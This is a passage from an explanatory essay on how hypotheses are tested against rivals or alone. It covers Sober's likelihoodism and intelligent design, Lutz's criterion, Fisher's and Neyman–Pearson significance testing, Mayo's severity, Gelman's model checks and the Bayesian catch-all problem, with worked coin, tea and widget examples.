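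Sober offers this as a counterexample to Quine's holism, understood as the view that evidence cannot affect a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions differently. It works only because we know the kit is one of two, both good. If a third company had sold kits with the labels reversed, the positive result would have told us much less about Newman. Astronomers who wondered about Uranus in the early 1840s had no such list of possibilities.

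### The case of intelligent design

Sober applied this view to intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent designer produced some features of living things. Critics often say that the claim is unfalsifiable, or that badly designed organs refute it. These criticisms are hard to combine, and in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, Sober (2007) finds problems with both.

The criticism that creationism is untestable is too simple, because some versions are easy to refute. One of Sober's examples is green creationism, the hypothesis that God made every living thing green. A single flamingo refutes it. Another is the hypothesis that a trickster God made living things look exactly as they would if they had evolved. Nobody can test this against evolution, because the two give every observation the same probability. But the flamingo favours both the trickster hypothesis and evolution over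 green creationism, and to the same degree. Whether creationism is testable therefore depends on which version its supporters mean and what they compare it with.

Sober cares most about a less specific version, the claim that an intelligent designer made complex adaptations such as the vertebrate eye, with nothing added about who the designer was. He calls it "mini-ID", according to *Sober explains what is wrong with "intelligent design"*, a summary from NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. Sober argues that this claim cannot be tested against evolutionary explanations.

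The best-known argument for design is William Paley's of 1802. Someone who finds a watch on a heath will conclude that a watchmaker made it, because its parts fit together so well, and Paley thought the same reasoning applied to the eye. Brigandt notes that the main alternative at the time was the ancient Epicurean idea that particles whirling at random had come together by chance. So Paley's argument can be stated as a proper comparison:

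P(the eye's features | design) > P(the eye's features | chance)

A defender of evolution could accept this and add that Darwin later proposed a third hypothesis with a higher likelihood than either. Sober instead objects to the left-hand side of the inequality, the probability of the eye's features if someone designed them. That probability depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. We know this for a watch because we know a lot about people and why they make watches. But Paley had to assume that the eye's designer wanted animals to see, and he had no evidence for this apart from the animals themselves.

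The same objection applies to the second criticism, in which critics say that no competent designer would have given pandas their clumsy extra "thumb". This also assumes that we know what the designer was trying to achieve, so the thumb is no more evidence against design than the eye is evidence for it.

More recent arguments for design often leave out Paley's comparison. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that some biological systems, such as a bacterium's rotating tail or blood clotting, cannot work without all their parts and so could not have evolved gradually. Sober finds that Behe sometimes treats this as impossible and sometimes only as very improbable, even on a single page. If evolutionary theory implied that such systems could not exist, their existence would refute it. But the theory includes chance processes as well as gradual selection, so it implies at most that they are improbable.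 For that to be evidence of design, Behe would need to show that they are more probable if someone designed them.

Supporters of design reply that archaeologists and fire investigators infer intelligent causes all the time. Brigandt answers that they can because they already know something about how people shape stones and set fires. A radio signal from space that listed the first thousand prime numbers would be a harder case. Most people would conclude that someone had sent it, though they would know nothing about the sender. Sober could reply that they would be assuming the sender was like us in some ways, such as thinking that prime numbers are a good way to attract attention. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his requirement less strict, because the evidence for that assumption comes only from human beings.

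The same dependence on auxiliary assumptions explains a long-running disagreement among critics of creationism. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, recalls that Larry Laudan thought creationism had been tested and refuted, while Michael Ruse thought it was untestable. Some creationists hold that the universe is only a few thousand years old. Given standard physics, the light we see from stars more than a few thousand light years away refutes this. Some reply that God created the light already on its way to us. This reply gives up the physics that made their view testable, so Ruse was right about the creationism that remains, while Laudan was right about creationism combined with standard physics.

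### Lutz's objections

Sober's fullest statement of his view is in his 2008 book, *Evidence and Evolution*, and Sebastian Lutz has examined it in the most detail. In Lutz's formulation, with slight changes, Sober's criterion is that H1 is testable against H2 if and only if there are auxiliary assumptions A and a possible observation O such that:

1. P(O|H1 and A) and P(O|H2 and A) both have definite values.
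2. The two values differ.
3. There is good reason to accept A.
4. That reason does not depend on accepting H1 or H2, or on accepting O or its negation.

The last two conditions are the demand for independent support. Lutz (2011) argues in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* that they are far too weak, and that almost all theories turn out to be testable against each other. Sober has since discussed a simple version of the difficulty in a 2019 book on the design argument. For any theory, we can form the statement "If this theory is true, the Earth is not a cube." We have excellent grounds for accepting this statement, since the Earth is not a cube. The statement does not imply on its own that the Earth is not a cube, but it does when combined with the theory. So if good grounds for the auxiliary assumptions were enough, every theory would make a prediction.

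To solve this, Lutz requires what he calls an honest set of auxiliary assumptions. We must have good reason to accept each statement in the set, and the set must include every statement those reasons depend on. If our only reason for accepting "If there are undetectable angels, the Earth is not a cube" is that the Earth is not a cube, we have to include that fact in the set. The set then implies that the Earth is not a cube whether or not we assume there are angels, so adding the conditional does not make the angel hypothesis testable.

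A second group of objections concerns the comparison itself. As Lutz points out, replacing a property with a relation is not odd. Scientists improved on "warm" by introducing "warmer than" and eventually temperature. But unlike "warmer than", testability against a rival is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two theories has more empirical content, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether a theory is scientific.

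Sober also calls single hypotheses testable or untestable, which his criterion does not allow. He says that "Undetectable angels exist" is untestable and that "This coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads" is testable, without naming a rival for either. He uses both examples in his arguments, the first to show that a claim can be meaningful without being testable, and the second to show that Popper's criterion is wrong.

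The most awkward objection to Sober's criterion uses an example he credits to Greg Mougin, in which we know that Jones is sexually active and find out that she is pregnant. One hypothesis is that God created the eye, and the other is that Jones used birth control. The first has nothing to do with Jones, so if it is true, her chance of pregnancy is the same as for sexually active women in general. The second makes pregnancy less probable. The two likelihoods differ, so by Sober's criterion the first hypothesis is testable against the second, and Jones's pregnancy favours the first. The same would be true of a tautology, such as "Either God created the eye or he didn't."

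Part of this problem disappears if we compare only genuine rivals, which cannot both be true. "God created the eye" and "Jones used birth control" are not rivals, because both could be true. A tautology can't be a rival to anything that might be true. But it is easy to construct a genuine rival to "Jones used birth control", such as "God created the eye, and Jones did not use birth control." Her pregnancy favours this hypothesis over the first, and the part about God contributes nothing to the result. So a test between two genuine rivals can succeed even if most of the content of one of them is untestable.

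Restricting comparisons to rivals works better against another objection, which Brigandt takes from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Sometimes an observation proves H2 true and leaves H1 in doubt, yet H1 has the higher likelihood. For example, suppose you learn that a card is a spade. The probability of this is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black. The law of likelihood therefore implies that the observation favours "ace of spades" over "black", even though you now know that the card is black and there is only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace. But these hypotheses are not rivals, because the ace of spades is a black card. When two hypotheses exclude each other, an observation that proves one has a probability of zero under the other, so the other cannot have the higher likelihood.

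Brigandt thinks such cases force Sober to treat the law as a fallback for when a Bayesian calculation is impossible. This is close to what Sober does anyway. He writes that he is willing to be a Bayesian three days a week, a likelihoodist another three, and on Sundays a supporter of a third method, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data. He uses prior probabilities when there is evidence for them, such as data on how common a disease is, but not for theories such as evolution.

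### A test against no theory at all

Lutz wanted a criterion that applies to one theory at a time but still covers theories that yield only probabilities. He could not simply say that a theory is testable if it is testable against something, because the example of Jones shows that even a tautology passes. Instead he compares each theory with a tautology. A theory H makes observational claims if, for some possible observation O and an honest set of auxiliary assumptions A,

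P(O|H and A) ≠ P(O|A)

Adding the theory to what we already accept has to change what we expect to see. In the example of Jones, the hypothesis that God created the eye fails because it does not change her chance of pregnancy. The hypothesis that a coin is fair passes, unless we already assumed it was fair. A theory also passes if it gives an observation a definite probability where the auxiliary assumptions alone gave none. Falsifiability is the special case in which the theory's predictions are certain.

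When all the probabilities have values, the criterion also agrees with a standard Bayesian one, on which a theory is testable if some observation would change its probability. Leaving out the auxiliary assumptions to keep the formula short, the definition of conditional probability gives:

P(O|H) / P(O) = P(H and O) / [P(H) × P(O)] = P(H|O) / P(H)

So a theory makes an observation more probable exactly when the observation makes the theory more probable, and by the same factor.

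Lutz's 2025 paper uses a simpler version, in which the theory must raise the probability of some observation. It adds that a theory passes exactly when it is testable, in Sober's sense, against a tautology, or equivalently against its own negation if it has one. Lutz concludes that Sober can accept this criterion as a requirement for scientific theories, since it needs only concepts that Sober already uses and does not require assigning the theory a probability.

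The repair settles whether a theory is testable, but whether evidence supports the theory still depends on its rivals. P(O|A) is how probable the observation is before we add the theory, and that usually depends on what else might be true. In the bridge example, onlookers who disagree about whether to take Engineer C seriously can agree that Engineer A's hypothesis is testable, because it changes the probability of the outcome at 150 tonnes, but they will still disagree about whether the 80-tonne test supported it.

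## Fisher, Mayo and Gelman: testing a hypothesis with no stated rival

Significance tests require only one hypothesis. Sober classed them with the invalid form of modus tollens, but researchers in many fields rely on them. The British statistician Ronald Fisher made them popular in the 1920s. His best-known example is a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first.

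### Eight cups of tea

An experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four that had the milk poured first. The hypothesis under test, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is that she is only guessing.

There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, and only one is right. If she is guessing, her chance of a perfect score is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. She can get exactly three right in 16 ways, so a guesser has 17 chances in 70, nearly one in four, of getting at least three right. A perfect score is a good reason to doubt that she is guessing, but getting only three right is not.

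This calculation doesn't involve any other hypothesis. The experimenter needs no theory of how the order of pouring changes the taste, and no estimate of how often someone with a good palate would succeed. The test also needs few auxiliary assumptions. Because the order of the cups is random, a guesser's chance is 1 in 70 even if she has a habit, such as always choosing the first four.

The figure of 0.014 is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from the hypothesis's prediction as the one observed, if the hypothesis is true. Lehmann (1993) recounts in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* that Fisher proposed 5 percent as the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis and 1 percent as a stricter one. A high p-value does not establish the hypothesis. *The Lady Tasting Tea*, a popular history of statistics, explains that the test allows us to reject the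 claim that the woman is guessing but never to accept it.

Fisher's method avoids some of Sober's objections. Exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is improbable, but its p-value for a fair coin is 1, because every other result is farther from 500. Fisher also did not think one low p-value was enough. Inman (1994), in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*, quotes his 1929 advice that experimenters should claim to have demonstrated a phenomenon only when they know how to design an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result. This resembles Popper's demand for a reproducible effect. Nobody could make a roulette wheel repeat a particular sequence of 3,800 spins, but a woman who can taste the difference should succeed again. A guesser would get two perfect scores in a row only once in 4,900 attempts.

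Royall's example of the two urns is harder to answer. A researcher who drew the white ball and used the 5 percent threshold would reject the 2 percent hypothesis, although the only alternative fits the draw far worse. It is a mistake to ignore the possibilities when we know all of them. The strongest case for Fisher's method is an experiment like the one with the tea, where nobody can list them all.

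### Gosset's letter and the Neyman–Pearson theory

William Gosset was a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin who published his statistical work under the name "Student", as Zabell (2008) recounts in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*. In 1926 he wrote to Egon Pearson, a young statistician in London, about what justifies rejecting a hypothesis. Gosset argued that a result, however improbable under a hypothesis, counts against it only if some alternative makes the result more probable. On this view, a perfect score with the tea is evidence against guessing because a woman who could taste the difference would be much more likely to achieve it.

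Pearson developed the idea with the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman, beginning with *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (Neyman and Pearson, 1928). Lehmann writes that they were answering a question Fisher had not raised about why a researcher should use one summary of the data rather than another. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses. It lands heads exactly 500 times, so a test that counts heads gives no evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A test that counts changes from one toss to the next gives 999, which a fair coin would produce less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The hypothesis that the coin is fair does not determine which of these to count. *"Student" and small-sample theory* (Lehmann, 1999) uses Gosset's letters to trace his part in solving this problem.

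Neyman and Pearson's solution was to state the alternatives and consider two kinds of error. A researcher can reject the hypothesis when it is true, or accept it when an alternative is true. The researcher limits the probability of the first error, often to 5 percent, and then looks for the test with the lowest probability of the second. A test's power is its probability of rejecting the hypothesis when the alternative is true. When there are just two hypotheses, each giving definite probabilities for the data, the most powerful test rejects the first when the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is high enough.

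The right balance between the two errors depends on their consequences. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, quote Neyman and Pearson's comparison with a court, which must weigh the danger of convicting the innocent against that of acquitting the guilty. Neyman's own example was a test for poisonous impurities in a drug, where approving a toxic batch is much worse than returning a safe one.

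Neyman regarded such tests as rules for action that would keep errors rare in the long run. But a low error rate does not mean most rejections are correct. Mayo (1996), in *Why Pearson Rejected the Neyman-Pearson (Behavioristic) Philosophy*, describes an example from the statistician Irwin Bross in which four in five new painkillers are no better than the standard one. If researchers test 100 of these drugs at the 5 percent level, they will approve about 4 of the 80 ineffective ones. Even if they also approve all 20 effective drugs, about 4 of their 24 approvals, or 17 percent, will be wrong.

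Pearson wanted the tests to help scientists learn from data as well as guide their actions. In *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* (Pearson, 1955), he took responsibility for the "original heresy". Mayo explains that he meant his insistence that a test take alternatives into account.

Fisher opposed the new theory for the rest of his life. He pointed out that nobody can calculate the probability of the second error from the null hypothesis alone. In the tea experiment, that probability depends on how good the woman's palate is, which the experimenter is trying to find out. He also thought experienced researchers already know which discrepancy interests them and do not need a mathematical theory to choose it. Lehmann accepts that the second error depends on the alternative but argues that researchers still need to consider power, for example when deciding how many observations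 to make.

### 550 heads in 1,000 tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 550 times in 1,000 tosses. If it is fair, we expect about 500 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15.8, so this result is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number. The table compares three hypotheses about the coin.

| Probability of heads | Probability of exactly 550 heads | Two-sided p-value | Likelihood ratio against the fair coin |
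|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00017 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.025 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.60 | 0.00015 | 0.001 | 0.87 |

The p-values are two-sided, meaning they include results equally far from the expected number in either direction. Fisher would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because its p-value of 0.002 is well below 1 percent. Under the law of likelihood, however, the result slightly favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, by about 1.15 to 1, but favours a 55 percent coin over a fair one by about 150 to 1. So a likelihoodist cannot say whether the 550 heads count against the fair coin without knowing the rival.

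The Neyman–Pearson method gives different answers depending on how the researcher balances the two types of error. Suppose the only alternative to the fair coin is the 60 percent coin. At the 5 percent level, the best test rejects the fair coin if there are at least 527 heads. A researcher who sees 550 heads therefore accepts the 60 percent coin, although the likelihood ratio slightly favours the fair one. A researcher who wants both errors to be equally rare will instead require 551 heads, which gives each error a probability of about 0.0007. With 550 heads, this researcher keeps the fair-coin hypothesis. Neither conclusion is attractive, because 550 heads is more than three standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts.

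This is an example of Mayo's objection that a comparison can favour a hypothesis that is only the best of a bad lot. More data can make the problem worse. If the coin lands heads 55,000 times in 100,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio favours the fair coin over the 60 percent coin by about 960,000 to 1. Someone who considered only those two hypotheses, and had thought them equally probable, would become almost certain that the coin was fair. Yet the result is more than 31 standard deviations from the 50,000 heads expected of a fair coin.

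A likelihoodist can correctly reply that the ratio is meant to show only that the data favour a fair coin over 60 percent, not that the coin is fair. The remedy is to consider 55 percent as well. But a researcher can tell from the low p-value that another hypothesis is needed, even before anyone has thought of one.

For a coin, the two methods agree more than they seem to. As the seven of hearts showed, a high likelihood ratio is less impressive if someone chooses the rival after seeing the data. The 55 percent hypothesis is the one that best fits 550 heads, so we should ask how often a fair coin would give results that favour the best-fitting bias at least this strongly. This happens when it lands heads at least 550 times or at most 450 times, which again has a probability of about 0.002. The p-value for the coin is therefore also the probability of finding such a strong rival by luck. With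 the cards, the same calculation gives 1, because every card favours some trick deck over a normal one by 52 to 1.

### Mayo's severity

A low p-value does not show how biased the coin is. Neither does a strict Neyman–Pearson report, which, as Mayo points out, describes a result just past the cutoff in the same way as one far beyond it. Her concept of severity is meant to fill this gap. As Roberts summarises it in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and if the test would probably have produced data that fitted it less well if the hypothesis were false.

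The claim that the coin lands heads more than 52 percent of the time would be only just false if the true figure were exactly 52 percent. Such a coin would give about 520 heads on average, and fewer than 550 with a probability of about 0.97. That probability would be higher if the true figure were lower. The claim therefore passes with a severity of about 0.97. The table shows the same calculation for other claims.

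| Claim about the probability of heads | Severity with 550 heads |
|---|---|
| Above 50 percent | 0.999 |
| Above 52 percent | 0.97 |
| Above 55 percent | 0.5 |
| Above 57 percent | 0.1 |
| Above 60 percent | less than 0.001 |

So the data are good evidence that the chance of heads is above 52 percent, but poor evidence that it is above 57 percent, since a 57 percent coin would give at least 550 heads about nine times in ten. Someone who accepted the 60 percent coin because the fair coin had failed would be accepting a claim the test had hardly probed. Severity also helps with very large samples, in which trivial departures from the hypothesis produce low p-values. A coin that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time will typically reach a p-value of 0.002 after 2.5 million tosses, but the claim that its chance of heads is above 50.2 percent would have a severity below 0.001.

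A severity of 0.97 means that if the coin landed heads 52 percent of the time, the test would have given a lower result 97 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Unlike Popper's measure, it does not require P(E), so it does not depend on how probable anyone thought the biases were beforehand.

But to test "above 52 percent", the tester still has to work out what would happen if its rival, "52 percent or below", were true. This is easy for a coin because the two claims cover every possibility, provided the tosses are independent and the probability of heads stays the same. Mayo's method doesn't require a separate theory to compare with the first, but the tester still has to be able to derive definite probabilities from the claim's negation.

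### Severe tests of large theories

It is much harder to say what would happen if a theory about the whole universe were false. Roberts argues that, by Mayo's definition, none of the tests that Newton's theory of gravity passed were severe. If general relativity is true, nearly all of those tests would still have come out as Newton's theory predicted, because the two theories' predictions differed by less than the instruments could detect. It doesn't matter that nobody had thought of general relativity at the time, because severity depends on how often a theory would pass the test if it were false, not on what people knew.

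General relativity has the same problem. For any theory that has passed its tests so far, we can describe another that adds a field too weak to detect anywhere we have looked but strong elsewhere. Both theories make those tests' results equally probable. Roberts cites experiments showing that objects of different materials fall in the same way, to about one part in a trillion for some materials. The results would have been the same if this rule failed only in distant regions of space.

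Mayo replies that scientists can severely test smaller claims, each of which rules out a particular way for the theory to be wrong. The 1919 eclipse seems to show how. If the errors of the 4-inch telescope at Sobral followed a bell curve, the claim that starlight was deflected by more than 1.5 arcseconds passed with a severity of about 0.996. That is enough to reject the Newtonian value of 0.87 arcseconds without naming another theory.

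Roberts objects that testing even this claim requires a further assumption. The photographs show that the stars' images shifted, but a cloud of gas or dust between the Sun and the Earth could have bent some of the light. To test the claim that the light bent as it passed the Sun, astronomers have to assume that nothing else along its path bent it, and they could not severely test that assumption against every possible cause. Larry Laudan called Mayo's strategy "balkanization" and said it changed the subject, because the original question was what evidence supports the theory as a whole.

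Laudan suggested measuring severity relative to the rivals available at the time. By that standard, Newton's theory could have passed tests in 1800 that were severe then but no longer count as severe. However, the standard would also make Mayo's account comparative, much like Sober's. Roberts prefers to measure severity relative to stated background assumptions. To stop people from choosing assumptions that make any hypothesis pass, he favours those that let scientists measure the same quantity in several independent ways, because disagreement between the measurements would show that something was wrong.

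Roberts's criticism applies only to the tests a theory passes. Undiscovered rivals can explain why a false theory keeps succeeding, but its failed predictions are wrong whether or not rivals exist. In Popper's account, too, rivals affect how much a passed test supports a theory but not whether a failed test refutes it.

### Checking a model without a replacement

All the calculations about the 550 heads assumed that the tosses were independent and that the probability of heads never changed. If either assumption was false, the p-value, the likelihood ratios and the severities could all be wrong. Some Bayesian statisticians check such assumptions with methods that resemble Fisher's tests.

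George Box argued for this in 1980, proposing that statisticians compare the data with what the whole model, including the prior probabilities, predicted. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend a later version in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013). The statistician fits the model to the data, then uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size. If the real data differ from the simulated data in some important respect, the model is wrong in that respect.

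In the coin example, the fitted model gives heads a probability of about 0.55 on every toss. Counting heads again wouldn't test the model, because the statistician used that count to fit it. So the statistician counts how often the result changes from one toss to the next. In nearly all the simulated data sets, this happens between about 445 and 545 times. If the real tosses changed only 400 times, that would be evidence against the model, because results would have repeated more often than it predicts. The check wouldn't show whether this happened because the person tossing the coin had a regular flick of the wrist, because someone copied parts of the record twice, or for some other reason.

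Gelman and Shalizi describe how Gelman and colleagues modelled the effect of income on voting in each American state, at first assuming that the effect was equally strong everywhere. When they plotted the survey results against the fitted curves, they saw that the model did not fit. This misfit led them to a better model, in which the effect varied by state. With it they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election that model failed too, and they had to expand it again.

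Gelman and Shalizi note that statisticians disagree about the details of model checks but agree that their purpose is to "reject a Bayesian model without recourse to a specific alternative". Gelman and Shalizi do not test whether a model is exactly true, because in social science they are sure in advance that it isn't. Gelman's 2008 *Comment* describes checking as a way to understand how the model and the data differ. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman regards this philosophy as essentially error-statistical, like Mayo's, though he acknowledges that it is underdeveloped.

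They have another reason not to rely on comparisons alone. When every model under consideration is false, Bayesian updating tends to settle on the one closest to the data, as it did with the fair coin and the 60 percent coin, and that model may still be badly wrong about what the researcher wants to know. Adding a "none of the above" option does not easily solve this, because someone has to specify how probable the data would be if that option were true.

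Gelman and Shalizi also write that by about 1900, Mercury's orbit, the Michelson–Morley experiment and several other problems had made it clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although nobody had a replacement. This is convincing as a claim about the whole body of theory, but less so about Newton's law of gravity, because astronomers could still suspect that unseen matter near the Sun was affecting Mercury's orbit. Duhem's problem limits model checks in the same way, since a failed check doesn't by itself show which assumption is wrong.

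### Does choosing a measurement bring in a rival?

Popper's choice of the proportion of heads seemed to bring in an unnamed rival hypothesis, and supporters of Gosset's view can say the same of these tests. The experimenter counts correct cups because people might be able to taste the difference, and the statistician counts changes between tosses because the coin or the person tossing it might make one result depend on the last.

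Defenders of single-hypothesis tests accept much of this. Fisher wrote that the same data can contradict a hypothesis in several ways, and that different tests suit different kinds of contradiction. Gelman and Shalizi advise statisticians to think of an error that would spoil their conclusions, then choose a summary of the data that would reveal it.

The choice matters most when researchers make it after looking at the data. Almost any data set is unusual in some respect, so someone who searches long enough will find a low p-value. Inman reprints a 1935 letter by Karl Pearson, Egon's father, that shows how much such choices can change a result. The astronomer James Jeans had a theory about the shapes of the orbits of double stars. Its p-value was below 1 in 2 million when tested against all 116 stars in his data, but 0.79 when tested against only the 83 with the least elongated orbits. Jeans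 left out the rest because very elongated orbits are hard to detect, but Pearson noted that Jeans had not explained his exact cutoff.

So tacit rivals influence which tests researchers choose, but that doesn't make the result a comparison with them. We can't predict from "she can taste the difference" how often she will be right, or from "the coin has a habit" how many changes to expect. Neither hypothesis gives the data a definite probability, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them. To calculate the figure of 1 in 70, we need only the hypothesis that she is guessing and the random order of the cups. The figure would be the same if the experimenter had chosen eight cups on a whim or had expected her to fail.

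Gosset's point applies better to what we should believe after the test. If the woman had claimed to identify the cups by telepathy, most people would put a perfect score down to luck or cheating, because they would find telepathy so implausible. The p-value would still be 0.014, because it measures how badly the result fits the hypothesis of guessing, not how willing we should be to abandon that hypothesis.

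Karl Pearson had a more basic objection to Fisher's claim, made in the same 1935 exchange, that tests can reject hypotheses but never establish them as certainly true. Pearson argued that if a hypothesis is false, its opposite must be true, so a test that can reject one claim can also establish another. He concluded that a statistician can call a hypothesis false only when it gives the observations a probability of zero, and should otherwise say only that it fits well or badly.

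Fisher could have accepted the first step, since rejecting "the coin is fair" means accepting "the coin is not fair". Inman observes that both men left the alternative unstated because they took it to be the negation of the hypothesis under test. But "the coin is not fair" gives 550 heads no definite probability until someone specifies how probable each possible bias is.

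## The Bayesian view: the rival is everything else that might be true

Bayesians are willing to specify those probabilities. They use Bayes' rule to compare a hypothesis H with the claim that it is false:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

Because H and not-H cover every possibility, the odds between them give the probability of H. Two stated rivals may both be false, so the odds between them show only how probable each is relative to the other. But to calculate the probability of H after an observation E, we need P(E|not-H), the probability of E if H is false.

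### Averaging over the rivals

Sometimes that probability is easy to find. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), imagines a factory with two machines. The new one makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1 percent are defective, and the old one makes 1,000, of which 3 percent are defective. You pick a can opener at random and it is defective. If the new machine didn't make it, the old one did, so P(E|not-H) is 0.03. The probability that it came from the new machine falls from 5/6 to 5/8.

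Usually there are many ways for a hypothesis to be false. P(E|not-H) is then an average of the probabilities that the rivals give the observation, with each rival weighted by its own probability. For rivals R1, R2 and so on:

P(E|not-H) = [P(E|R1) × P(R1) + P(E|R2) × P(R2) + …] / P(not-H)

The table applies this to the coin that landed heads 550 times in 1,000 tosses. H is the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and each row is based on a different assumption about what an unfair coin would be like.

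| If the coin is unfair, its probability of heads is | Probability of 550 heads if unfair | Likelihood ratio against the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 0.025 | 150 |
| anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, all equally probable | 0.005 | 29 |
| anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, all equally probable | 0.001 | 6 |

The ratio is lowest in the last row because most of the biases it allows, such as 10 or 80 percent, make 550 heads practically impossible and so lower the average. Costa (2025) argues in *Evidence and Elimination* that this averaging explains what is wrong with ad hoc theories. A theory with an adjustable quantity may fit the data perfectly at one setting, but its average fit over all the settings is low. An example is the law of gravity with an exponent chosen to match Mercury's orbit.

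However, the penalty depends on how widely we spread the probability. Here that choice alone changes the result from 29 to 6. A difference of a factor of five seldom matters for a coin, because anyone can toss it more times. But for a scientific theory, people may have no idea how to spread the probability.

### Jaynes on alternatives

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), argued that asking whether data refute a theory has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternatives. In one of his examples, a factory has eleven machines, one of them faulty. A third of the faulty machine's widgets are bad, compared with a sixth of those from the other ten. An inspector tests widgets from a box that came from an unidentified machine, so the probability that it came from the faulty one starts at 1/11.

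Suppose every widget the inspector tests is bad. After seven of them, the probability that the box came from the faulty machine is about 0.93, and after twenty it is over 0.9999. Now suppose the inspector had also allowed a one-in-a-million chance that something had gone badly wrong and 99 percent of the widgets were bad. The probability of the faulty machine is then still 0.91 after seven bad widgets, but about 0.00003 after twenty. The same twenty widgets are therefore overwhelming evidence for or against the faulty machine, depending on whether the inspector compares it only with the normal machines or also with the third possibility.

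An observation that fits a hypothesis can count against it. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined in 1967 that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. Picking a black crow is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence that not all crows are black.

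Fisher's supporters could reply that twenty bad widgets in a row would alarm any sensible inspector, even one who had never thought of the third possibility. If the faulty machine made the widgets, the chance of such a run is less than one in three billion. Jaynes's partial answer was to calculate how strongly the data could favour any rival of a certain type. If a rival gives each widget the same independent chance of being bad, the data can favour it over the faulty machine by at most 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. For the 550 heads, the limit is 150 to 1. Someone who had thought a fair coin 10,000 times as probable as all the biased ones together should therefore still favour it by at least 67 to 1.

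This comes close to testing a hypothesis without a stated rival. A high limit gives the inspector a reason to look for another explanation, much as a low p-value does. But it doesn't show that a plausible one exists, and the inspector still has to choose which type of rival to consider. If any rival is allowed, including one invented to predict the exact sequence of heads and tails, the limit for 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is always 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

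### The catch-all

The inspector could list every kind of box worth considering, but scientists can rarely list every theory, as Duhem argued about the wave and particle theories of light. The philosopher Abner Shimony called the hypothesis that none of the stated theories is true the "catch-all". It includes every theory that nobody has thought of. To calculate the probability of the wave theory, a Bayesian needs to know how probable the observations are if the catch-all is true.

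Salmon called this probability "totally intractable". Some undiscovered theory may imply exactly what we observed, but others will imply something else, and we can't average over theories we have never seen. Estimating that average would mean guessing how science will develop. Sober's point about "the coin is biased" applies here too. An astronomer can't work out from "general relativity is false" how far starlight will bend near the Sun, and Sober thinks we have no objective way to decide how probable each alternative theory is.

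Shimony recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high prior probability, because scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of the right one. This is sensible advice about P(not-H), but it doesn't make P(E|not-H) any clearer.

Salmon proposed avoiding the catch-all by using Bayes' rule only to compare stated theories. His position is very similar to Sober's, except that Salmon keeps the prior odds and treats them as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. He accepted that the method can be used to rank theories but not to calculate how probable any of them is.

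Ranking theories against each other can miss that all of them are inadequate. Brewster, who studied the dark lines in sunlight, complained that the wave theory could not explain why a gas would stop one wavelength and let through another almost identical to it. The particle theory, which Brewster preferred, could not explain it either. Comparing the two would have shown at most which did less badly. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all (the hypothesis that neither theory was true) was looking very strong at this point, and the dark lines later contributed to the overthrow of classical physics.

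Scientists can put an upper limit on the probability of a hypothesis without knowing anything about the catch-all. A reader named Corey, commenting on Mayo's post *Comment on Falsification*, pointed out that giving the catch-all a probability of zero produces this limit for each stated hypothesis. In the bridge example, Engineer C's hypothesis had a probability of 0.02 after the 80-tonne test, assuming that A, B or C was right. Allowing for a fourth possibility can only lower that figure, because the fourth's share comes from the other three. A's 0.49 would also fall, perhaps to 0.3 or to almost nothing. So leaving out the catch-all can make us too confident that a theory is true, but not too confident that it is false. However, we can reject C's hypothesis this way only if a stated rival did much better. If every stated hypothesis fails equally badly, their relative odds stay the same.

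### How often scientists miss serious rivals

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all is a practical problem. He was concerned with serious theories that fit the evidence at least as well as the accepted one but that no scientist had thought of, not with deceiving demons. He looked for such theories in nineteenth-century research on heredity.

Charles Darwin thought that the parts of a parent's body directly cause the matching parts of the offspring. As Ruhmkorff (2011) recounts in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Darwin didn't consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because the same inherited material had shaped both. Francis Galton didn't consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on its relation to others. August Weismann didn't think of a way for specialised cells,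 such as skin cells, to contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all these ideas, which is why Stanford counts them as serious alternatives.

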